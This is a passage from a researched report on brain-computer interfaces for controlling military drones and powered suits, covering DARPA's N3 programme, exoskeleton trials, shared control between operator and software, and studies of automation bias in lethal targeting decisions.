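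T5 compared controlling the drone to playing a delicate musical instrument and never asked to shorten a session. He said that when he pulled down his little finger, the other fingers sometimes followed and "the whole thing goes down and to the left". In separate finger tests, the researchers left a trained decoder unchanged to see how long it would last. T5 could no longer complete trials reliably after 20 minutes on one day and 53 minutes on another. The click decoder in the previous section lasted about three months without retraining, so fine control may be much less stable than a simple command. A drone operator might have to recalibrate several times during a long mission.

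### N3 and the search for an interface without surgery

The implanted volunteers in these tests all had paralysis. DARPA acknowledges that the risks of surgery have limited implants to people with a clinical need, which rules out most soldiers. In March 2018 it announced the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3), which aimed to give able-bodied service members an interface as precise as an implant. DARPA wanted a portable device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue within 50 milliseconds. It listed controlling uncrewed aircraft as one possible use.

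DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists the teams it funded and their methods:

| Team | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles, delivered to the brain without surgery, that convert electrical signals into magnetic ones and back |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Ultrasound to guide light into and out of the brain for reading; electric fields for writing |
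| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Light that detects small changes in active brain tissue |
| Palo Alto Research Center | Ultrasound and magnetic fields, for writing only |
| Rice University | Scattered light for reading; neurons made sensitive to magnetic fields for writing |
| Teledyne | Small magnetic sensors for reading; focused ultrasound for writing |

The four-year programme was to reach human trials in its last phase. *The US military is trying to read minds* (MIT Technology Review, October 2019) put the budget at $104 million and described the first results, which came from mice. Students at Carnegie Mellon were stimulating a slice of mouse brain to collect baseline data. The Johns Hopkins team had used light to detect brain activity in a mouse ten milliseconds after it flicked a whisker, but still had to show that this could work through a skull.

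DARPA now lists N3 as complete. No published result from the programme shows anyone controlling a drone, even in a simulator.

N3's manager, Al Emondi, presented the program as a way to preserve human control. He expected some future conflicts to move too fast for people to manage with existing technology, and said a better interface could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". But the 50-millisecond target covers only the exchange of signals between brain and device, and would not shorten the time commanders need to understand a situation and decide.

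### Choosing a destination or a task

The Australian Army used a much simpler signal to direct a robot dog. At a training area in Canberra in May 2022, Sergeant Damian Robinson wore an augmented-reality headset that displayed white squares, each representing a place and flickering at its own frequency. When he concentrated on a square, his visual cortex produced brain waves at a matching frequency. A sensor at the back of his head detected them, a decoder identified the square, and the robot went to the place it represented.

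Robinson could choose among six locations but did not steer the robot, and had practised in eight two-hour sessions. He told the Australian Department of Defence (2022) that "you don't have to think anything specific" and only need to focus on the flicker. The system appealed to the army because he could keep his hands on his own weapon. However, the signal was the same whether he meant to give an order or just looked too long at the wrong square.

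Others have used the same approach with drones. In 2021, the British firm Ultra Electronics built a prototype that let a user make a drone take off, turn and land by staring at a screen, DroneDJ reported. *An Innovative Brain-Computer Interface Interaction System Based on the Large Language Model* (2025) describes software that creates a menu for the task at hand. For a drone, the menu lists flight paths and speeds, and the user can choose only from those options, by looking at a blinking square.

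In the newest demonstration, held in Manchester in late September 2026, an operator from the start-up NeuroDoctrine flew three small commercial drones while wearing a headband with sensors over the visual cortex and keeping his hands in his pockets. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), the operator triggers pre-programmed tasks, which the drones perform by themselves. Preparing the headband for a new user takes about six hours.

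NeuroDoctrine claims 98% accuracy, a delay of less than 300 milliseconds and the ability to control more than 500 machines per operator, but it has published no test data for these figures. Even at 98% accuracy, one command in 50 would be wrong, and in a swarm a single error could misdirect hundreds of machines. The company's founder, Zied Tayeb, argues that nobody can trust fully autonomous systems with weapons. His headband would keep a person involved, but how much that person decides depends on what each pre-programmed task includes. An operator could start a search and decide later whether to attack, but might not get that choice if the task itself ends in an attack.

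### Wheelchairs, robot dogs and cars

In China, people with brain implants have begun to control robots outside the laboratory. In December 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced results from two patients in their thirties with severe paralysis. One steered a wheelchair around his neighbourhood and sent a robot dog to fetch a food delivery. In the trials, a robotic arm also picked up a cup so that a patient could drink. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers achieve progress in clinical trial of brain-computer interface* (2025) reports that combining two decoding methods improved performance by more than 15%.

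The researchers also cut the delay between recording a brain signal and executing the command to less than 100 milliseconds. This is short enough for steering to feel natural, and the patient compared it to controlling a character in a video game. This delay does not include the time he took to notice something and decide how to respond.

China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (2025) reports the team's claim that nobody had previously controlled a power wheelchair or a robot dog by thought alone. The Australian demonstration came three years earlier, so the claim about the dog is true only if it excludes systems that require the user to look at flickering targets. Neither news report explains how much of the errand the dog did by itself, though its software presumably controlled at least its legs. Another Chinese patient, who received an implant from the Shanghai company NeuroXess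 in October, later controlled smart-home devices and humanoid robots, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025).

In the United States, the paralysed man whose clicks Zou and colleagues measured also controlled a commercially available vehicle. Some current American military work has a different aim. Sternstein reported that the US Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million project with the company Neurable to find out whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. The headphones would be a passive BCI.

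Israel's defence ministry has said it wants operators to control drones with brain signals. Alona Barnea, who heads its neurotechnology division, told a conference in February 2026 that researchers were still studying how drone operators could use brain interfaces, according to Calcalist. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post concluded that such interfaces cut reaction times "from seconds to milliseconds", but cited no test.

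### Why a swarm needs goals

Piloting becomes harder with each extra aircraft. T5 used four continuous signals to fly one quadcopter, so flying ten in the same way would take forty. Adding electrodes would help, but slowly. Willsey and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio of their decoded movements followed

ratio = B × Nᵐ

where N is the number of electrodes, B is a constant and m was between 0.34 and 0.43. To double the ratio, they would need roughly five to eight times as many electrodes. The user would also have to watch ten aircraft at once, which no decoder can make easier.

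Goal selection avoids most of this. A choice among nine equally likely commands carries log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, whether the command goes to one drone or a hundred. T5 achieved 2.6 bits a second in the finger task, and at that rate, the choice would take just over a second. This advantage disappears if each drone needs its own goal, so the operator has to command the swarm as a whole or in a few large groups.

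In a 2016 experiment at Arizona State University, one person guided three drones through a narrow loop with a joystick and an EEG cap, according to Mobility Engineering's *Drone Control*. The user thought about spreading the group out or drawing it together, and software turned this into movements for each drone. *HI-GVF* (2025) describes a system in which a person watches several robots through a drone overhead and guides them with an EEG cap, a wristband that senses muscle activity and an eye tracker.

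| Test | Machines | What the brain signals controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2013 | One real quadcopter | Direction of flight |
| DARPA, 2016–17 | Three simulated aircraft | Height and sideways course of the leader; sideways course of the others |
| Arizona State, 2016 | Three real drones | Spacing of the group |
| Australian Army, 2022 | One real robot dog | Choice of six destinations |
| Willsey and colleagues, 2025 | One simulated quadcopter | All its movements |
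| NeuroDoctrine, 2026 | Three real drones | Choice of pre-programmed task |

Nobody in these tests piloted more than one real aircraft by brain signals alone. One person can command a swarm because the drones fly themselves, and this works without a brain interface. In the U.S. Army's *West Point Swarm Trooper research advances autonomous landmine detection*, a cadet explains that one soldier can organise a swarm "quite manageably as they all fly autonomously". A brain interface would free the soldier's hands and might save a fraction of a second, but the drones' software would still do most of the flying.

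Goal selection also changes what happens after a mistake. A pilot who sees the drone veer left can correct it at once, so a brief decoding error may hardly matter. A robot given the wrong destination keeps going until it arrives or somebody cancels the order. People can notice the error during the journey if the system shows them which goal it has accepted. If the goal is a target to attack, the time left to cancel depends on how far away the weapon is and whether its software waits for confirmation.

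### No decision to fire

None of these experiments required users to decide whether to release a weapon, judge whether a person on the screen was a lawful target, or hold fire because a civilian had appeared. Users steered drones through rings, chose waypoints or fetched a delivery. According to Kryger and colleagues, even the F-35 simulator sessions tested only whether the volunteer could fly.

The results therefore provide little evidence about how an operator would handle steering and firing together. T5's trouble with his little finger suggests one risk. An unintended movement of the other fingers sent his virtual drone off course, but he could steer it back. If one of those fingers had controlled a trigger, the same movement could have fired a weapon.

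## Powered suits that respond to nerve and brain signals

If a powered suit's decoder misreads the wearer's signals, the error would move the wearer's body and any weapon they are holding, rather than a remote machine as with a drone. The risk depends partly on which signal the suit uses, because an earlier signal saves time but may come before the wearer has decided to move.

### How a suit senses a movement

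The simplest method measures forces and joint angles. When the wearer's thigh pushes against the frame or the knee starts to bend, motors add force in the same direction. Electrodes on the skin can detect a movement earlier by picking up a muscle's electrical activity, which starts before the muscle pulls hard enough to move a limb. Movement-related activity in the brain starts even earlier, and a suit can record it through EEG or implants.

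| Sensor | When the signal arrives | How a suit could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Force and joint sensors | Once the wearer has started to push or move | A stumble or a shove from someone else looks like a step |
| Muscle electrodes | Typically some tens of milliseconds before the limb moves | Tensing a muscle to brace or grip looks like a movement |
| EEG | On average 182 milliseconds before the movement in the ankle test described earlier | Preparing a movement, or unrelated brain activity, looks like a command |
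| Implants | Brain activity starts first, but decoding for a suit has taken about 0.35 seconds or more | The same, though the signal is clearer |

Brain signals offer a head start, but decoding them can easily use up that time. An implant also gives a good signal only if it is in the right place. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Brain-Computer Interface Control of Walking Exoskeleton with Bilateral Sensory Feedback* that two earlier implant systems for walking performed worse than one that used EEG. They suspect this was because the implants lay over parts of the brain that mainly control the arms.

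### The Grenoble trial

The best-known test of a brain-controlled suit took place in Grenoble. *An exoskeleton controlled by an epidural wireless brain–machine interface* (Benabid, Costecalde and colleagues, 2019) describes the work with a 28-year-old man with tetraplegia, or paralysis affecting all four limbs. He could bend his elbows and partly move one wrist, and he steered his wheelchair with a joystick.

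Surgeons made two five-centimetre openings in the man's skull and placed an implant in each. The implants rested on the membrane around the brain without penetrating it. Each had 64 electrodes, but the radio link could carry data from only 32. He was strapped into a 65-kilogram suit with 14 motorised joints, and a computer on its back decoded his brain signals within 350 milliseconds.

The decoder gave him continuous control of the suit's arms. He could move each hand in three dimensions and rotate each wrist. The legs had only an on-off switch, which started an automated 3.5-second walking cycle. The suit could not keep its balance, so it hung from a ceiling harness.

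In six walking sessions two months after the operation, he covered 145 metres. The switch responded correctly to 72.6% of his attempts but averaged 7.1 false activations a minute, about 70 times the rate of the click decoder described earlier at its more sensitive setting. If each false activation ran a full cycle and none overlapped, unrequested walking would have filled about 25 seconds of every minute.

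He later used both of the suit's arms to reach for targets and hit 70.9% of them, though his fingertips travelled nearly ten times the direct distance. This was a remarkable result for a man who could not have reached the targets by himself, but a soldier would need far more precision to aim a rifle.

The trial's first patient never used the suit. His implants stopped communicating as the surgeons were closing the wound, and the surgeons had to remove them. The team corrected the fault before the second operation. Benabid described the aim as "'repaired man', not 'augmented man'", according to AFP's *Paralysed man walks again with brain-controlled exoskeleton* (2019). Tom Shakespeare of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, who was not part of the team, called the system "a long way from usable clinical possibility".

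### From moving a suit to moving muscles

A later decoder let a patient with the Grenoble implants control the same eight arm and wrist movements for six months without recalibration. *Long-term stability of ECoG signals measured with WIMAGINE implant* reports that the implants' signals were still stable after about seven years in one patient and five in another.

Researchers have also used these implants to move the patient's own body. *Brain-controlled functional electrical stimulation restores bimanual object manipulation in chronic tetraplegia* describes two participants who used both hands at once while electrodes on the skin stimulated their muscles. Physics World's *Brain spine interface enables natural walking after spinal cord injury* describes another system, which sends the decoded intention to a stimulator that activates the leg muscles. The review *Advances in Neuromodulation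 and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury* reports that this system let one person walk over ground again, with a decoding accuracy of 80–90%.

The mental command does not have to resemble the movement it causes. *Brain-Computer interface control of stepping from invasive electrocorticography upper-limb motor imagery* (Cajigas, Davis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a 24-year-old man with a brain implant could start steps in a walking device by imagining movements of his arm or hand. This is useful for someone who cannot move, but a healthy soldier uses both arms constantly and might trigger an unintended step by reloading a rifle.

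### One person's brain, another person's legs

Lim and colleagues had one person control the suit while another wore it. The volunteer controlling it was a 50-year-old woman who could walk normally and had electrodes between the two halves of her brain to help doctors plan epilepsy surgery. She sat in a hospital bed and made stepping movements when she saw a prompt on a screen. An experimenter wore the suit, which walked when the decoder detected that the volunteer was stepping.

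The decoder calculated the probability that she was moving her legs and compared it with two thresholds. The suit started walking when the probability rose above the first and stopped when it fell below the second. The gap between the thresholds prevents the suit from rapidly starting and stopping, but it also keeps the suit walking, once it has started, while the probability is between them.

The suit's movements closely matched the on-screen instructions (correlation 0.92), but lagged them by an average of 3.5 seconds, including the woman's reaction time. At its usual pace of one step every two seconds, the suit would take one or two more steps after the instruction to stop appeared.

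She could not interrupt a step, because the suit's program fixed each one in advance and nothing could change it while the leg was swinging. During the swing, the system stimulated her brain so that she felt a tingling in the matching leg. It paused decoding during this time because the stimulation would have disturbed the recording. If she had changed her mind halfway through a step, the decoder could not have detected it.

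### What armies have tried

Armies have mostly tested simpler equipment that helps soldiers carry or lift loads. In 2018 the US Army paid Lockheed Martin to develop Onyx, which has motors at the knees to help soldiers climb with heavy packs. In 2022 soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division tried SABER, a harness that uses elastic bands instead of motors to take strain off the back. Russian and Chinese state bodies and media have shown load-carrying frames for clearing mines and hauling supplies to mountain posts. Public evidence on how well this equipment works is patchy and comes largely from manufacturers and armed forces. No army is publicly known to have issued a suit controlled by brain signals.

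US Special Operations Command attempted a much more ambitious suit, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS). It announced the project in 2013, after a commando died entering a building in Afghanistan. The suit was meant to have sensors, displays, armour over most of the body and motors to carry the weight. In early 2019 James Smith, the command's head of acquisition, said the prototype was unsuitable for close combat. The command gave up on the complete suit and kept some components for other uses.

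Any such design is difficult partly because more armour needs stronger motors, which need bigger batteries, which add weight. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department, reported a similar problem more widely. Existing suits often got in the wearer's way and made the body use more energy, although their purpose was to save it.

### The forecast in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*

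Emanuel and colleagues spent a year assessing how machines joined to the body might change warfare, and discussed their results with 50 specialists. They chose four technologies they considered feasible by 2050. One was neural implants for controlling weapons, mentioned earlier. Another was a network of fine optical threads under the skin that would send pulses of light to make muscles contract. This technique, optogenetics, normally requires genetically modifying the cells to respond to light.

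External sensors, for example in the soldier's boots, would send data to a central controller, which would activate each muscle when needed. Emanuel and colleagues thought the most likely use was to restore movement after an injury. The network could also coordinate the soldier's body with a powered suit, which might solve the problem of suits hindering their wearers.

Two further uses would reduce the soldier's control. The first is "automated hazard avoidance", in which the network would presumably move the body away from danger before the soldier reacted. In the second, the controller would "take control of the motions of a warfighter's limbs" so that a novice could perform an unfamiliar task like a professional. The scenario does not specify whether the soldier could override the controller, or whether the task might be firing a weapon.

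This is a forecast from expert judgement, and the study states that it does not represent official policy. Electrical stimulation can already move a paralysed person's hands, so a machine can in principle work someone's muscles. But the Grenoble participants intended their movements themselves, whereas a controller running a programmed movement would need, at most, the wearer's agreement to switch it on.

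### Amplifying, starting or blocking a movement

A soldier in a powered suit is present at the attack and can look around freely, so may notice someone dropping a weapon outside the view of a drone's camera. The soldier is also in danger, which leaves less time to judge and a stronger reason to shoot first. Because the weapon moves with the soldier's body, people nearby can see it being raised, a warning they would not get from a drone operator who doesn't need to move.

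How much the soldier controls that movement depends on what the suit does. No one has published a test of an armed soldier in a brain-controlled suit, so the following is inferred from how suits work.

A suit that only amplifies movement leaves the soldier in control, because the soldier still aims and pulls the trigger, much as any rifleman does. If the motors add twice the force that the wearer applies, a push of force F becomes 3F, and the total falls to zero shortly after the wearer stops pushing. The main danger is that the suit also triples the force of a flinch.

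A suit that starts a movement from a brain signal could act before the wearer has finished deciding. People sometimes prepare a movement and then cancel it, and a suit that responded to the preparation might already have raised the arm. If the wearer's finger was on the trigger, the jolt could fire the weapon. A motorised glove could also fire it. The Grenoble researchers plan to use such a glove in stroke rehabilitation, according to CEA's *Brain-Computer Interface*. Wearers could resist a suit or glove only if its motors were weaker than their muscles or gave way under pressure.

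Fellow soldiers who saw the rifle rise would also be unable to tell whether the wearer or the suit's software had raised it. Investigators would face the same problem unless the suit recorded its signals.

Designers could avoid much of this risk by using the brain signal only to ready the motors, and moving the suit only when muscle or force sensors confirm that the wearer has begun to move. This would sacrifice part of the gain in speed. Paralysed people could not use such a suit, but soldiers who can fight on foot could, because they have working muscles.

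A suit that can block movement lets somebody veto the wearer's actions. For instance, software might stiffen the arm when the rifle points at a friendly soldier. The block has to come before the shot because nobody can divert a bullet in flight, and at 900 metres a second it covers 100 metres in about a ninth of a second. But if the software mistook an attacker for a friend, the wearer would be unable to shoot back.

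### Locking a suit from a distance

A remote lock would give this veto to a colleague. In the nearest published equivalent, Lim and colleagues let their experimenter quickly disable the brain interface. The interface used a small motor to press the suit's ordinary step button, so disabling it would presumably have prevented the next step but let the current one finish. That is acceptable on a hospital walkway, but to prevent a shot, a lock would have to act in the middle of a movement, and the colleague would first need time to notice the danger.

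A lock that froze every joint would be the most dangerous for the wearer, who could fall in mid-stride or be stuck in the open under fire. Cutting power to the motors would in principle leave the wearer free to move, but they would have to carry the weight of the suit. The Grenoble suit weighs 65 kilograms, and few people could run for cover in it without power. Locking only the weapon would be much safer, since the soldier could still move, hide or surrender.

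Any radio-controlled lock also needs a rule for signal failure. If the suit locks, an enemy with a jammer can immobilise or disarm a whole squad. If it stays unlocked, jamming removes the colleague's veto. A forged lock command would be as harmful as a forged command to fire. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that attacks on brain interfaces could have unpredictable physical effects on their users.

The designer would also have to choose whether the soldier wearing the suit could override the lock. With an override, the lock could still block a false activation, because the soldier would have no reason to override it, but it could not stop a soldier determined to carry out an unlawful attack. If the soldier could not override it, a colleague watching through a poor video link could disarm a soldier who had correctly identified an attacker.

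## The software between the operator's intention and the weapon

A drone that flies itself to a chosen point and a suit that finishes a step by itself both depend on software that completes the user's command. Engineers call this shared control. It makes weak brain signals far more useful, but the software then determines part of what the machine does. Other software may already have influenced the operator by recommending a target, so the operator could depend on AI both to decide on an attack and to carry it out.

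### From a noisy command to a finished action

Suppose an operator uses a BCI to steer a camera towards a vehicle. The decoder produces a rough command, such as "left and slightly up", which may be wrong. The software has a list of things the operator might want to reach, which it gets from a map or by recognising objects in the picture. It uses the latest command and the previous few to estimate which one the operator most likely wants, then adds its own command in that direction. The operator sees the camera move and responds, and the process repeats.

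Most shared control in BCI research has been modest. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* found 18 papers that explicitly discussed it, 27% of those reviewed. Researchers mainly used it for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation. At the lowest level of shared control, sensors only give the user information. At higher levels, sensor data has more influence on the machine and the user's commands have less.

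The simplest way to combine the two commands is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α)h + αr

Here h is the human's decoded command, r is the software's command, u is what the machine does, and α is the weight given to the software's command, from 0 to 1. Suppose the software steers towards a target with strength +1 while the operator, who has just recognised a civilian, tries to steer away. The table shows the result if the decoder detects the operator's command at full strength (−1) and at only a quarter of its strength (−0.25).

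| Software's weight (α) | Result if the decoder reads −1 | Result if the decoder reads −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.38 |
| 0.8 | +0.60 | +0.75 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

A positive number means the machine keeps moving towards the target. With a clear signal, the operator can turn it away as long as the software's weight is below 0.5, but with a weak signal, the operator loses control once that weight passes 0.2. A designer therefore can't show who is in control by quoting the weight alone, because control also depends on how well the decoder reads the operator.

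### When the operator and the software disagree

In many systems the weight changes from moment to moment. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot that takes more control as it becomes more confident about what the user wants. Its designers capped the software's weight at 0.8 so that the user would always have some influence. But at the cap, a user needs a command more than four times as strong as the software's to reverse the movement. A user who keeps steering elsewhere should eventually lower the software's confidence and regain control, but this takes time.

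In the same system, users can hand control to the robot by giving no input, which is convenient for someone tired of steering a robot arm. On a weapon, the same design would let an attack continue if the operator hesitated or the decoder missed the operator's signal.

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that users often lose authority when a robot is confident about their intentions. It also describes designs that leave the user in charge and replace a command only if it would lead to an unsafe state. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting robots while they learn, gives the person more control when their command differs from the software's, when the software is uncertain, or when they push hard. It shifts control gradually so the person has time to adjust.

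The *BlenDAgger* rule suits a hand-held controller better than a brain signal, even though it seems the obvious choice for a weapon. Someone who pushes a joystick the other way almost certainly means it, but a decoded brain command that points the other way may come from a change of mind or a decoder error, and the software cannot easily tell which. Engineers add shared control to a BCI because the decoder makes so many mistakes. They therefore have good reason to let the software overrule commands that look wrong, but those would include an operator's late change of mind.

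To avoid this, the software could smooth and correct commands that move the weapon towards an attack, but accept any plausible command to turn away, so that it could not smooth out an operator's attempt to stop the attack. This is similar to the separate thresholds for firing and aborting suggested earlier.

### The UCLA copilot

The best-known test of AI assistance for a BCI is a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. An earlier draft, Lee, Lee and colleagues' *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), describes the method in detail.

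Four people took part, one of them a man paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps and moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, where they had to hold it for half a second. The paralysed man steered by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both legs, or by keeping still. The others moved their hands and feet, so their results do not show what they could have done by imagining movements.

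The copilot, a neural network, received only the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, and had to infer the person's goal from how the cursor had moved. It gave each of nine possible goals (the eight targets and the centre) a "charge" that pulled the cursor towards it, like an electric charge. The system then added 0.6 times the decoded velocity to 0.3 times the copilot's velocity.

With these weights, the copilot could overcome an opposing command only if its pull was more than twice as strong. But the pull roughly doubled each time the cursor's distance to a goal halved, until the cursor was almost there, so the person had the most influence at the start of a movement and the least near the end.

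The results fit this pattern. In the draft, the copilot made no statistically clear difference to how long people took to first touch the target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets a minute, and the others 2.3 times as many. The published paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*, gives his improvement as 3.9 times.

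This is a large gain for someone who cannot use his legs and does not want brain surgery, but it depends on a short list of goals. The researchers trained the copilot on simulated users who always wanted one of the nine goals. The training did not include users who wanted none of them, as an operator would after deciding that nothing in view is a lawful target.

### A robot arm that grasps by itself

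In a second test, the participants steered a robot arm over a table with four blocks and four crosses. Camera software typically found the objects in 350 to 400 milliseconds. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically, and when it came equally close to a cross, it put the block down.

In one version of the task, the person had to move a named block to a named cross, and any wrong choice counted as a failure. The paralysed man failed all 32 attempts without the copilot but succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 32, 8 of 16 and 30 of 32.

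In a longer version, the participants had to place all four blocks in order but could correct their mistakes. The paralysed man finished with 93% of the blocks in the right place, and the others with all of them. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes. The tasks differ in other ways, but much of the gap between 31% and 93% probably comes from the chance to pick up a misplaced block and try again, which an operator can't do after a missile strike.

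The researchers consider it an advantage that the user can grasp a block without a separate "click". In an armed system, that click would be the operator's command to fire. If a gun worked on the same principle, its software would fire when the operator steered the sight close enough to something it recognised as a target, even if the operator only wanted a better look.

The arm's software also made mistakes. In some early trials it considered the direction the paralysed man was steering, as well as the distance, before it acted. This should have helped it follow his intentions, but it twice failed to put a block down on a cross the arm had reached, and once picked up the wrong block when he had steered to the right one. The team then relied on distance alone.

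The results also come from people whose signals the system could decode well enough. The team tested two other people with paralysis for a day each but stopped because it could not reliably decode their attempted leg movements. Other mental commands, which the team did not try, might have worked for them.

### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of having caused an action. It matters for weapons because an operator who feels that the software is doing something they did not ask for has a reason to intervene.

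Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, cite user studies in which people felt less agency and more frustration when control switched between them and the robot. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, say that highly automated systems leave users feeling less empowered. Their system for a shared kitchen offers three settings, from assisted steering to full automation. Lee and colleagues also warn that shared control can reduce the user's autonomy and cause frustration.

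Engineers try to remove the frustration of sharing control with a robot in a kitchen. Zeng and colleagues worked on a continuous form of shared control, in which the robot's share of the movement has no obvious beginning or end. This could be a mistake for a weapon, because an operator annoyed by a switch in control also knows that the software has taken over, and smooth blending could remove that signal. An armed system would need to display the software's contribution separately, for instance by showing which target it has inferred before it starts to steer.

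### Advice about whether to kill

Shared control acts on a command the operator has already given. AI can also affect the decision itself by classifying targets for the operator. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. Participants played drone operators and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

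The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. It had introduced itself as fallible, but the participants did not know that its advice was random and never learned whether they had been right. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
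| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers in 65.1% of cases when a plain machine displayed its disagreement as text, and in 67.9% when a humanoid disagreed with gestures and facial expressions. They followed the robot more often if they rated it as intelligent or had felt unsure of their first answer.

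Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not model real military targeting. A drone crew can look at the target again and ask other people, but these participants had only a fading memory of a picture, so it was reasonable for them to listen to a second opinion. The result is still worrying, because an operator who glimpses a blurred figure and cannot check is in much the same position.

The participants also did not always switch their answer when the robot disagreed. If they had, accuracy in the laboratory would have fallen to about 28%. They were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong, and less likely to switch when they had first seen civilians rather than enemies.

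### Does training help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that allowed more checking. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

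People who knew very little about AI changed their answer after its advice in about 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits. These rates include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Holbrook and colleagues.

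Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians. The paper's summary statistics put the rates at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both.

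The cadets also paid more attention to how good the advice was likely to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the civilians were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The civilians took the test in 2022, and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also students answering a survey for a little course credit, so we don't know how they would behave in combat.

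Better AI will not necessarily improve human oversight. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking. Trusting a system too little can also cause deaths. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft.

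Armed forces already use AI to find targets, without any brain interface. With the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to identify targets, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used the system to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. How people respond to an AI's recommendation is therefore already a practical problem.

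### A pilot with five drones

People disagree about whether neural links would help a person supervise such AI or make that person more dependent on it. Enemark examines this question using the "Loyal Wingman" drones, which would fly beside a crewed fighter. One of the most advanced, the Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, can reportedly carry two small bombs, and an AI system called Skyborg can control many of its functions.

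A pilot flying nearby has some advantages over a crew on another continent. The radio link is shorter, which makes it harder to jam and removes a satellite delay of up to a few seconds. If a civilian appears after launch, those seconds could be enough to divert the missile.

But the pilot is also flying a fighter. In Enemark's example, a drone's AI quickly produces a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy, and the pilot might miss the error in the rush. The director of Boeing's drone programme has acknowledged that data from the drones could overload the pilot. A vice president of the arms maker Raytheon reportedly suggested in 2022 that pilots might send drones towards an enemy position and "have them just fire at will". This would avoid the overload, but the pilot would no longer decide whether the drones fire.

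Supporters of neural links, such as the manager of DARPA's N3 programme, want a faster connection to keep people involved. Enemark quotes a 2020 study by Anika Binnendijk and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, which predicted that BCIs could become "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged" at machine speed. Katrine Nørgaard and Michael Linden-Vørnle argued in 2021 that soldiers linked to such networks could stay in the loop and apply legal and ethical judgement. Enemark partly agrees. Signals within the brain are faster than movements of the body, so a pilot with a BCI could in theory override a mistaken attack sooner.

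Enemark nevertheless opposes the idea, partly because an enemy might treat a captured pilot with an implant as still armed, but mainly because the link could affect the pilot's judgement. The drone's AI would send data straight into the pilot's brain. The pilot might then stop experiencing the AI's conclusions as something separate that could be wrong, and "overriding" them would no longer make sense. Enemark cites Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such a soldier to a minotaur, a creature with a human body and a non-human head.

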